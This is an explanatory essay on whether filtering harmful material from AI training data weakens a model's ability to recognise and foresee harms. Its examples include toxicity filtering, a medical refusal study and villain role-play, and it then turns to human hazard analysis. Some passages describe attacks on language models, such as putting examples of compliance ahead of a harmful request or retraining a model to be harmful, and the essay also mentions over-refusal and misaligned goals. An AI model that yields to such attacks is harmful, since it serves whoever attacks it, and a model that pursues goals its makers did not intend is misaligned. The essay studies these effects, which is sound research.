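Models with real gaps in their training data are weak compared with the strongest models, which have had almost nothing withheld from them. More historical text will only partly make up the difference in capability. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of it, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A model trained on filtered text could be stronger, since its makers can keep most modern text, but forgery is hard to filter out.

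An open problem also specifies what to look for, and a proof can be checked. The payments agent has neither advantage. If somebody asked a frontier model that had never learned the word "forgery" how a stranger might profit from a company that pays whatever invoices it receives, the model would very probably find the answer. But nobody asks the payments agent that question when an invoice arrives with a new account number.

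## Whether a system shielded from a harm is worse at recognising it

A payments agent that never thinks of forgery may still be safe if something else warns it, so the claim about foresight needs separate evidence. Most of the relevant experiments test the easier task of recognising a harm that is already present. They mainly concern toxic language, such as insults, threats and abuse of particular groups. Some developers were already filtering such language out of training data in 2019.

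### Filtering out toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured how such a filter affects a language model. They used an automatic classifier to score web pages for toxicity, removed the pages above a chosen score, and trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the rest. They tested how well each model identified toxic statements and how often it wrote toxic text. The table compares these models with one trained on all the pages.

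| Text removed before training | Change in identifying toxicity | Change in writing toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Most toxic 2% | −0.7% | none |
| Most toxic 5% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Most toxic 14% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Most toxic 24% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Most toxic 39% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Least toxic 8% | +1.4% | +15.6% |

Filtering made the models worse at identifying toxicity, but only slightly until the filter became very strict. Removing about a quarter of the text reduced the models' toxic writing by a third and their ability to identify toxicity by less than 2%.

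Scores fell more on difficult cases than the averages show. Two of the four identification tests came from DynaHate, a collection of statements that people wrote to fool a classifier. Under the strictest filter, the scores on these two tests fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6, while the scores on the other two fell by less than 2 points. Forgers also design their work to get past a check, so the DynaHate results are more relevant to the payments agent.

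The strictest filter removed 39% of the text, and a model may do worse simply because it was trained on less. But when Longpre and colleagues removed the 54% of pages that another classifier rated lowest for quality, identification improved by 1.8%. In a second dataset, removing code and mathematics (19% of the text) left identification almost unchanged, while removing books (only 7% of the text, but with a lot of strong language) reduced it by 1.3%. The content of the training text therefore seems to matter more here than the amount.

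Before each test, Longpre and colleagues also trained every model on labelled examples of the task. This extra training did not close the gap, which gives the repair claim some support. But even the most heavily filtered model identified most toxic statements, so it had a concept of toxicity, though it used it less well than the other models did.

### Adding toxic text back

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, did the opposite and added toxic text to clean text. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum where abuse is common. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the data, in steps of 5 points, so the total ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. Li and colleagues trained two models on each mixture.

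The more 4chan posts a model was trained on, the better it detected toxic statements about minority groups. The amount of clean text was fixed, so models trained on more toxic text were also trained on more text in total, which might have improved detection. Li and colleagues compared models trained on equal totals and found little difference on a test of general knowledge, but they did not make this comparison for detection.

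They suggest that exposure helps because of how networks store features, which are the properties of a text that a network tracks. A network often represents a feature as a direction in its internal activity, like the directions for harmfulness and refusal described earlier. If it has more features than dimensions, some of the directions have to overlap. On a flat sheet of paper, for example, two lines can cross at right angles, but a third line through the same point can't be at right angles to both.

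Li and colleagues studied this overlap in a toy network that had to represent 12 features in four dimensions. The features were sequences, four from each of three artificial processes. For each feature, they measured the largest overlap with any other, from 0 for directions at right angles to 1 for directions along the same line, and called this the feature's entanglement. If the network had spread the 12 directions as evenly as possible, the average entanglement would have been 0.43, but it was around 0.8 for features that appeared often in training. Features from a process that the network had rarely seen were more entangled, and they became less so as Li and colleagues restored the missing data.

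When the directions for two concepts overlap, a system can still represent both but has trouble telling them apart. Suppose the payments agent's direction for forgery has an overlap of 0.9 with its direction for new suppliers. An honest invoice from a new supplier then registers 90% as strongly on the forgery direction as a real forgery does. The agent has some information about forgery, but can't act on that information without also stopping many honest invoices. If its developers weaken the forgery direction to prevent misuse, they also disturb how the agent deals with new suppliers.

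A network with four dimensions has far less room to represent features than a language model, so Li and colleagues looked for signs of the same effect in Olmo-1B. They fitted a simple classifier to each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, and tested how well each head's activity separated toxic from harmless statements. Average accuracy was only about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher in the model trained on 25% toxic data than in the one trained on none, but the first model also had more heads that were especially accurate. Li and colleagues then listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. About 11 were toxic in the model trained on 4chan data, compared with 6 in the other model. The model trained only on filtered text therefore still represented toxicity, but less distinctly.

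A more distinct concept should also be easier to control. Li and colleagues tested this by steering the models, which means shifting the activity of the 30 most useful heads away from toxicity while a model writes. The table gives the toxicity of the resulting text on a scale from 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts. The last column shows how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so a higher number means more damage to its general ability.

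| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
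| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on toxic posts wrote more toxic text than the clean model. With weak steering it wrote much less than the clean model, and the two lost almost the same amount of general ability. Stronger steering is harder to compare, because the same setting damaged the model trained on toxic posts more. It is fairer to compare that model under medium steering with the clean model under strong steering, since their prediction errors are close. The model trained on toxic posts then does much better on the first set of prompts (8.2 against 19.8) and slightly worse on the second (14.3 against 13.3).

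The benefit peaked at about 10% toxic data. Above that, steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the clean one. Exposure also helped when Li and colleagues trained the models to prefer harmless answers, without steering. On the first set of prompts, the clean model then had a toxicity score of 38.9, and the model with 10% toxic data had 27.5. With ordinary training on good examples, the advantage from exposure was less than 2 points.

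Shielding a model from toxic language therefore makes it worse at spotting abuse and makes it harder for its makers to stop it from producing abuse. But these experiments test only a weak form of the foresight claim. Even in the cleanest model, the concept of toxicity was blurred rather than missing, and the blurring made detection modestly worse.

### Why a medical filter had the opposite effect

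Rathi and Radford got a different result with medicine. They took their largest models, already trained to hold a conversation, and trained them further to decline health questions in one sentence while still answering ordinary requests. They repeated this training with three random seeds. They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds, using another language model to identify the refusals. To do well, a model had to learn that health questions were the ones to decline.

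The model trained with placeholders instead of medical tokens had almost no medical knowledge, yet it learned to refuse about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, which had a good deal. Its refusals of ordinary requests did not notably increase.

This benefit depended on how the filter worked. In a milder version of token filtering, medical words stayed in the training text, but the model was not trained to predict them. That model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering did badly because it refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

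Rathi and Radford suggest that these models mostly separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which would explain why medicine and toxicity differ. A medical question stands out because it contains words the filtered model has hardly ever seen. But an insult can consist entirely of ordinary words. A model trained on polite text has seen "your", "sort", "go" and "home" many times, so it has to recognise the insult from how someone is using them together.

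A model that declines whatever looks unfamiliar can refuse a harmful request without recognising the harm. If medicine is unfamiliar to it, it would refuse to say what a bone cyst is as readily as to name a fatal dose. This may be good enough for a developer who wants the model to avoid medicine altogether, but it is little use to the payments agent. Forgers deliberately word their invoices like genuine ones, so a forged invoice would not look unfamiliar.

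### The distinction between knowledge and propensities

O'Brien and colleagues instead explain the conflicting results by distinguishing precise knowledge from propensities, which are general tendencies such as writing abuse or going along with harmful requests. They suspect that a model sometimes has to understand a bad propensity to resist it, so filtering can backfire. With precise knowledge, a model cannot reveal facts it never learned.

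Part of their evidence comes from models that another group had built. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined filtering with several ways of teaching a model about harm. They had a language model rewrite harmful web pages to explain what was wrong. A page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child what lynchings were. They also turned some of the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request, such as one for help with fraud, and explains why. The full combination reduced the success rate of attacks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38.8% to 8.4%, although the model also refused some harmless requests.

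That result doesn't show what filtering contributed. O'Brien and colleagues report that, in Maini and colleagues' experiments, models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data, after both had received safety training. They also tested two of the 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on filtered data and one not. The filtered model resisted harmful retraining only slightly better, and it was much more vulnerable to an attack that puts examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests before the real request. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that both models are small and that the results may not carry over to leading systems.

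The hypothesis fits the broad pattern, but it is about whether filtering suppresses a behaviour in the model. A model might be easy to provoke into abuse and still be good at recognising abuse by others, or the reverse. The hypothesis also cannot explain Rathi and Radford's results on its own. Medicine counts as precise knowledge in all their experiments, yet one filtered model learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, while another learned to refuse them badly. The subject was the same, so the difference must come from the kind of filter.

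A model's ability to recognise a harm may depend more on whether the harm looks unfamiliar to it. Replacing every medical token makes medicine look unfamiliar. Document filtering leaves medical words scattered through other texts, so the model may find them familiar without understanding them. This would explain why the document-filtered model did worst, though none of these studies tested that explanation directly.

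Recognising a forgery takes precise facts and a general suspicion that a stranger might be lying about who sent an invoice. Like toxicity, this suspicion combines familiar ideas, so filtering would probably make the payments agent somewhat worse at suspecting forgeries, particularly clever ones, but not unable to suspect them.

Maini and colleagues' rewriting would avoid even that loss. The agent's makers could rewrite an account of how a clerk forged invoices, rather than delete it, so that it describes how an auditor caught him. But this defeats the original purpose of exclusion, because the makers would again have to rely on the agent's disposition not to commit the fraud.

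### From recognition to prediction

In all the experiments so far, the model was shown the harm or asked about it. Foresight also requires anticipating a harm without that prompt. The payments agent recognises a forgery if it looks at an invoice and judges that someone probably forged it. To predict one, it has to judge from the company's procedures that someone will probably try forgery, before any forged invoice arrives.

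An agent can be able to recognise a harm without being able to foresee it, and vice versa. A classifier trained on 10,000 labelled forgeries might catch most of the next thousand without predicting that forgers will switch to fake delivery notes once the company starts checking bank details. A finance director might correctly expect forgeries in August, when she is away, but be unable to tell a good one from a genuine document.

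Prediction probably depends more on having the concept than recognition does. A forged invoice contains clues, such as a strange font or a new account number, that can make an agent suspicious even if it has only a vague idea of what might be wrong. An agent that has only a description of the company's procedures has no forgery to examine, so it has to imagine the forger, what he wants and how he might get it. The small losses in the toxicity experiments could therefore understate the effect of exclusion on foresight, but those experiments cannot show by how much.

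### Models that play villains badly

One way to predict what a malicious person will do is to imagine being that person. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a related skill by asking leading language models to play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. The paragons included Jean Valjean, the reformed convict of *Les Misérables*, and the villains included Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel boy king of *Game of Thrones*. Each model received a description of the character, a scene, and an instruction to perform as an expert actor.

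Another language model then checked the performance for anything that did not fit the character and rated each lapse from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score starts at 5 and loses half a point for every point of severity, with a small extra penalty for the worst lapse and a small bonus for longer dialogues.

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
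| Villains | 2.62 |

If the dialogues are equally long, the gap between paragons and villains is about one extra minor lapse per character. Nearly three-quarters of that gap falls between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, so the models' difficulty starts with selfishness rather than cruelty. This matters for the payments agent because a forger, who wants the money and may not care whether anyone suffers, is usually closer to an egoist than to a villain. The models lost the most points on traits such as "manipulative" and "deceitful", and they often replaced subtle malice with open aggression.

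These models probably had the concept of deceit, since they were trained on an enormous amount of human writing. The scoring method also gives some evidence that they had it. If the scores are reliable, a language model can detect when a performance is not deceitful enough, which requires some idea of what deceit looks like. Yi and colleagues attribute the problem to safety training, which rewards models for being honest and helpful. They found that a model's general quality in conversation poorly predicted how well it played villains, and that models with strong safety training did particularly badly.

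Unwillingness may not be the whole explanation, because villains may be harder to play. Yi and colleagues point out that a convincing villain often has to combine malice with traits such as ambition and cunning. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by asking a model, out of character, what the villain would do next. If the model describes a patient deception that it failed to act out, it has the concept and something else is interfering with its performance.

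A model that plays villains badly might therefore still predict them well. The weakness would affect foresight mainly when somebody uses the role-play to predict what real villains will do. Suppose the company rehearses for fraud by having one AI system play a forger and another check the invoices. If the first system sends angry demands for payment instead of a plausible request to update bank details, the second will catch every attempt. The company will then conclude that it is safe from forgers, even though the rehearsal included no convincing forgeries.

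### An experiment that would test foresight

This evidence does not include a model that had to foresee a kind of attack it had never learned about. Researchers could train two models from scratch on equal amounts of text, replacing everything about a particular fraud in one model's text with unrelated text of similar quality. They would first have to check that the filtered model lacked the concept, for instance by seeing whether it could tell new cases of the fraud from honest mistakes.

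The researchers would then give both models descriptions of real companies and ask what losses each company should expect in the coming year and which precautions it should buy. The questions must not mention fraud, since that would supply the missing idea. They could score the answers against what later happened to the companies.

The comparison should include some losses caused by accidents, such as fires and typing errors. If the filtered model foresaw those as well as the unfiltered model did, but foresaw the fraud much less often, the missing concept would be the likely cause. A general decline would suggest that filtering had produced a weaker model. A third model, trained on all the text but taught to refuse questions about fraud, would show how much of any failure could come from trained refusal. The researchers could also give the filtered model a short explanation of the fraud and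 repeat the test with new companies. If its predictions then matched those of the unfiltered model, the gap would be real but easy to repair.

Foreseeing a fraud is hard, and a model small enough for researchers to train several times may be unable to do it with or without the filter. Rathi and Radford had this problem with a simpler task. Their smaller models did so poorly on medical questions, even without filtering, that comparing them with filtered models would have been uninformative.

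Choosing the attack is also difficult. An attack with its own technical vocabulary, such as a particular way of breaking into software, would be the easiest to filter out. But the filtered model would also have few other ways to arrive at the idea, so its failure would be weak evidence about forgery, which a model might work out from what it has learned about money and lies. A test with forgery would be more informative, if the researchers could find a way to remove the idea.

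## How human hazard analysis leaves scenarios out

Human risk analysts regularly do what the models in that experiment would have to do, which is to take a description of a power station or a company, list what could go wrong and recommend precautions. Accidents later show which scenarios the analysts missed, and inquiries sometimes show whether anyone had thought of them beforehand.

### Risk as a set of scenarios

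A risk analysis answers three questions, according to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. What can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet made up of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

With the losses used earlier, the payments agent's set for a quick check might be (honest error, 50%, 1) and (duplicate, 50%, 4). Kaplan and Garrick object to the common practice of defining risk as probability times damage, because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as the same. They prefer a curve that gives the chance of losing at least a certain amount. The payments agent's curve starts at 100% for a loss of 1, falls to 50% for a loss of 4, and is zero beyond that. Leaving out forgery therefore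 makes the average loss look too small and also removes the part of the curve that shows the large losses.

Kaplan and Garrick also argue that risk depends on what the observer knows. In their example, somebody had put a rattlesnake in a Los Angeles man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching in for his letters carried no risk, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. They hold that two rational people with the same evidence must reach the same assessment, but this is true only if both have the same scenarios in mind. The payments agent and an experienced clerk can read the same 20 invoices and disagree about the risk because only the clerk has a triplet for forgery.

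### The "other" category

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government assessment of nuclear accidents, objected that such analyses leave scenarios out. As Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase them, the true list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so the critics would never trust an analysis, however careful. Kaplan and Garrick agree that the list is incomplete, but they don't think this is a reason to build no reactors, because any alternative also has risks that nobody has listed. That reply is fair if the alternatives have about as many unlisted risks as reactors do, but a technology with a century of accidents behind it probably has fewer than a newly invented one.

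An analyst can make a list of scenarios complete by using broad enough categories. Kaplan and Garrick point out that even "pipe break" covers many sizes and kinds of break, each with slightly different damage. "Something is wrong with the invoice" would cover errors, duplicates, forgeries and any other problem, but no single damage figure or precaution would suit all of them. An analyst who wants useful scenarios has to be more specific, and then has no way to check that none is missing.

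Kaplan and Garrick's solution is to add one more category, "other", for every scenario that nobody has thought of. This makes the list complete by definition, and the analyst can then ask how probable the new category is. There is always some evidence about this, because no such scenario has happened yet; if one had, somebody would have put it on the list. The analyst can use this evidence in Bayes' rule. A catch-all hypothesis is hard to update when it has no likelihood, but here the analyst can work out the chance of seeing no such events from how frequent they are, without knowing what they are.

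If unlisted losses affect one invoice in 1,000, the chance of processing 3,000 invoices without one is about 5%. A clean record of that length is therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is lower. Ruling out rare disasters takes a much longer record. To be equally confident that a reactor's chance of an unlisted accident is below one in a million per year, we would need about three million years of combined operation of similar reactors without such an accident.

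The method also assumes that people recognise an unlisted event when it happens. The payments agent files forgeries as duplicates, so its count of unlisted losses stays at zero while the company loses money. The "other" category needs a damage estimate too, but Kaplan and Garrick explain only how to estimate how often such events happen. A company might keep money in reserve because of this category, but an engineer cannot use it to decide where to build a wall.

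### A car that fails to start

To use the "other" category well, people need a reasonable idea of how much their list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether they have one, using the diagrams engineers use to work out how a system might fail. A fault tree starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes, then into their causes. The failure in this experiment was a car that does not start.

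The full tree had six main branches, each with a list of specific causes. The battery branch, for instance, included lights left on and cold weather. A seventh branch was called "all other problems", and the instructions warned that the named categories probably did not cover everything. One group of students saw this tree, and two other groups saw versions with three branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 delays of a minute or more each branch would cause. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the average answers, shown here as percentages.

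| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29 students) | Second pruned tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
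| What "all other problems" should have been | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

In the first pruned tree, mischief and faults in the starting and ignition systems all belonged under "all other problems". The estimate for that category should have risen sixfold, from 7.8% to 46.8%, but it less than doubled.

Most of that small rise may not reflect any thought about the missing branches. If the students had ignored those causes and scaled up their other answers to total 100%, "all other problems" would have come to 12.8%, only slightly below the actual 14.0%. The students who saw the second pruned tree did a little better, with 22.7% where complete neglect would have given 16.7%, but they were still far from 61.1%. Slovic and colleagues report that a second study replicated the effect. In that study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower estimate of the total risk that a car would fail to start.

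Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. The 13 mechanics who saw the full tree put "all other problems" at 6.0%. The 16 who saw the first pruned tree put it at 21.5%, when it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics "almost as insensitive" as ordinary people, which seems slightly harsh, because the mechanics' estimate rose by 41% of the required amount and the students' by only 16%. The comparison is rough with so few mechanics, but experience probably helped, though clearly not enough to bring their estimate up to the correct level.

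The mechanics must have known that ignition systems fail, since repairing them was part of their job. The experiment therefore shows that people can overlook a hazard even when they have the concept for it. An agent without the concept would presumably do no better. Saying the word "ignition" could correct a mechanic's estimate, but the payments agent would first need to learn what forgery is.

### Why "all other problems" gets too little weight

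Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, examined three possible explanations of the effect: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Causes that are not on the diagram may come to mind less easily, which is the availability explanation. The categories may also be ambiguous. If a vandal drains the petrol tank and the diagram has no branch for mischief, people can reasonably count that as a fuel problem. Or people may find the diagram credible and assume that whoever drew it included everything important. To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how believable the cover story was and had people produce causes of the fault themselves.

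Only the first explanation involves failing to think of something. With ambiguity, the analyst has considered the cause but put it elsewhere, which does no harm if the precaution is the same. But misplaced trust in the diagram can be as dangerous as a poor memory, because reviewers of a hazard analysis usually start from the analyst's list.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general explanation in 1994, which they called support theory. They argued that people judge the probability of descriptions, not of the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If s(A) is the support for one description and s(B) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is

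s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

Listing the possibilities that a description covers usually increases its support, partly because the list reminds people of cases they would have missed. The phrase "all other problems" names none of the problems it covers, so it receives less support than a list of them would.

With the full tree, the students gave battery, fuel and engine problems a total of 53.3 points, starting problems, ignition problems and mischief 39, and "all other problems" 7.8. The first pruned tree did not name starting problems, ignition problems or mischief. If the three branches it did name kept their 53.3 points of support, the students' answers imply that "all other problems" had about 8.7, so the three omitted branches added less than one point to that category.

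Listing more hazards is only a partial remedy, because it can make risks look too large. Support theory implies that describing a hazard in detail tends to make it seem more probable, even without new evidence. Slovic and colleagues give the example of biologists who warned the public in the 1970s about remote risks from recombinant DNA research. The biologists soon regretted it, as the speculation grew more frightening and people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

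### Hazards that nobody imagined and hazards that somebody dismissed

An accident is missing from a safety plan either because nobody thought of it or because somebody did and the planners set it aside. Slovic and colleagues describe several cases that nobody seems to have thought of. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls.

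The DC-10 also shows how quickly a hazard can change from one kind to the other. After a cargo door blew out over Ontario in 1972, an engineer at the company that built the fuselage warned in a memo that it would happen again and destroy an aircraft, but his company did not pass the warning on. In 1974 a DC-10 crashed near Paris after losing its cargo door, and all 346 people on board died. By then the engineers had the concept they needed to foresee the accident, but nobody was willing to pay for the repair.

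The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan is a fuller example. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid. Emergency generators started, but less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of them, along with the equipment that distributed their power. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down. A government committee and a commission appointed by parliament each investigated and published their main reports by the summer of 2012. The heights below are approximate and relative to sea level.

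| | Height |
|---|---|
| Tsunami assumed in the original design, 1966 | 3.1 m |
| Tsunami assumed after a review in 2002 | 5.7 m |
| Ground on which the first four reactors stood | 10 m |
| Highest level in the utility's own calculation, 2008 | 15.7 m |
| Level the water reached in 2011 | 14–15 m |

The original figure came from the highest wave recorded at a nearby port, caused by a 1960 earthquake in Chile. Geographers already knew this approach was weak. Slovic and colleagues quote a 1962 study of American flood plains by Robert Kates, who found that residents treated recent floods as an upper limit. He blamed an "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred".

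By 2008, however, the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had a quite precise idea of the flood. A government body had warned in 2002 that an earthquake causing a large tsunami could occur anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast. TEPCO's engineers modelled an 1896 earthquake as if it had happened in the part of the trench off Fukushima, and calculated that the water would reach 15.7 metres. Managers doubted that the assumption was realistic, asked a professional society of civil engineers to study the method, and built no new defences in the meantime. TEPCO gave the figure to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

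In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the scenario was on the list and the engineers had worked out much of the damage. The disagreement was over the probability. The parliamentary commission's chairman concluded that the accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented".

The cause of the 2011 Fukushima tsunami was a surprise. Official forecasts had not included a magnitude 9 earthquake off that coast, although TEPCO had calculated a wave of similar height. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable, reasoning that a sea wall built for the calculated tsunami would probably not have stopped the real one, which was larger and came from a different direction. But a backup generator on a hill would have been useful in any flood, whatever caused it. The planners could have seen the need for one just by considering water above ten metres, an idea they had had for years.

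### The warnings before 11 September 2001

The 9/11 Commission wrote in its 2004 report that the most important failure was "one of imagination", but it also mentioned several people who had imagined very similar attacks. In 1995, a man involved in a plot to bomb airliners told the Philippine authorities that he had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In 1998, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, Richard Clarke, ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped it, partly because it seemed too unrealistic.

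The US aviation regulator had mentioned suicide hijackings in a presentation to airlines and airports earlier in 2001, but said there was no sign that any group was considering them.

So the idea was available, but the responsible agencies had not turned it into a scenario they planned for. The commission found that the CIA's counterterrorism centre had not analysed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon. Airlines still trained crews to cooperate with hijackers, on the assumption that hijackers wanted to negotiate. This was good advice for the hijackings covered in the training, but it was disastrous when hijackers intended to crash the plane, a case the training left out. On the fourth plane, passengers who learned by telephone about the earlier crashes stopped cooperating and tried to retake the cockpit.

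The warnings are easier to pick out now than they were at the time, when they were mixed in with many others that came to nothing. This is a good reason not to blame individual officials too quickly, but it means they had trouble choosing among the possibilities they knew about, not that they couldn't conceive of this one. The commission seems to have seen the problem similarly, because it recommended "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination" instead of just asking for more imaginative people.

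### Known and unknown unknowns

Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the term "unknown unknowns" famous at a 2002 press briefing, where he contrasted them with known knowns and known unknowns. The philosopher Slavoj Žižek later pointed out that the list lacked "unknown knowns", by which he meant beliefs that people hold without admitting it. Others use "unknown knowns" for information that an organisation has but does not use, which is the more helpful meaning here.

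| | What it means | Example from Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | A fact that the planner has and uses | The ground is 10 m above the sea |
| Known unknown | A question that the planner has asked but cannot answer | When the next large tsunami will come |
| Unknown known | Something people in the organisation know but leave out of the plan | The 15.7 m calculation |
| Unknown unknown | A possibility that matters and that the planner has not thought of | For most forecasters, a magnitude 9 earthquake off that coast |

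The same thing can belong in different rows for different people, as with the snake in the mailbox. A 15-metre wave was not an unknown unknown to TEPCO's engineers, but it could have been one to someone living near the plant. An organisation that decided to ignore a hazard may also be tempted to use the term as an excuse, calling the hazard unimaginable after the event so that its decision looks like bad luck.

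Only the last row is evidence of how a missing concept affects foresight. Many famous failures belong at least partly in the row above it, so they are better evidence of how organisations use the ideas they have than of what happens when they lack one.

### Allowing for error in the analysis

An analyst can make some allowance for an unlisted scenario without knowing what it is, by treating it as one of the ways in which the whole analysis might be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how. When a report says that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance, it gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, A that the argument is sound, and ¬A that it is not. Then

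P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A).

The vertical bar means "given that". Ord and colleagues work through an example in which the report's figure of one in a billion is P(X|A). The argument looks solid, so they put the chance that it is flawed at one in a thousand. They also assume that the catastrophe would be unlikely even then, again with a chance of one in a thousand. This gives

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

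or just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation would be that the report was wrong.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

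Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in a risk analysis into three kinds. The theory may be inadequate, the model may leave out something important, or somebody may have made a mistake in the calculations. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999, for example, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in a simple calculation. An analysis with 100 such calculations would have almost a 10% chance of containing at least one mistake, although many mistakes would not matter much. A missing scenario is a flaw in the model, and it is the hardest kind to find by checking the work, because every line of the calculation may be correct.

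The obvious objection is that P(X|¬A) is a guess. Keeping the other numbers the same shows how much depends on it.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Certain | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues concede that this term is usually even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. But they argue that when the original figure is extremely low, practically any reasonable guess for the term will be higher, so the correction will almost always raise the estimate. The argument is convincing about the correction's direction but gives little indication of its size, which in the table ranges from no change to a factor of a million.

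Past failure rates can sometimes replace the guess, though none exist for a catastrophe that has never happened. Slovic and colleagues note that about one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir is first filled. Suppose engineers calculate a one-in-a-million chance that a new dam will fail, and there is a 1% chance that their argument is worthless. They could use 1 in 300 as the chance of failure if the argument is worthless, which makes the overall chance about 1 in 29,000. This estimate is still rough, since dams with flawed designs presumably fail more often than the average dam, but it is much better than an arbitrary number.

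*Probing the Improbable* uses the Large Hadron Collider as its test case because some people feared that the particle collider, near Geneva, could destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) later suggested a chance of roughly one in 10 or one in 100 that the collider's safety assessment was in error, and concluded that this chance accounts for most of the upper limit on the risk. That limit is correct, but it assumes the worst case, in which an error in the assessment guarantees the end of the world. It is not an estimate of the risk, because the collider could be safe even if the argument for its safety contained a mistake.

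Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument can reduce the problem. If each argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million, and the overall estimate in their example would fall to about two in a billion. But arguments are often less independent than they look. Two teams that learned from the same textbooks may well leave out the same scenario, and the second team's agreement would then raise confidence without improving safety.

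### Unlisted hazards in AI safety cases

Some AI developers and regulators hope to use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in other industries already write them, starting by identifying hazards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says it is unclear which hazardous events developers should identify for the most advanced AI systems. Work on safety cases for AI has focused on catastrophic misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and on dangerous capabilities such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The paper also asks who should decide which hazards to include, which matters a lot if a regulator will judge the safety case.

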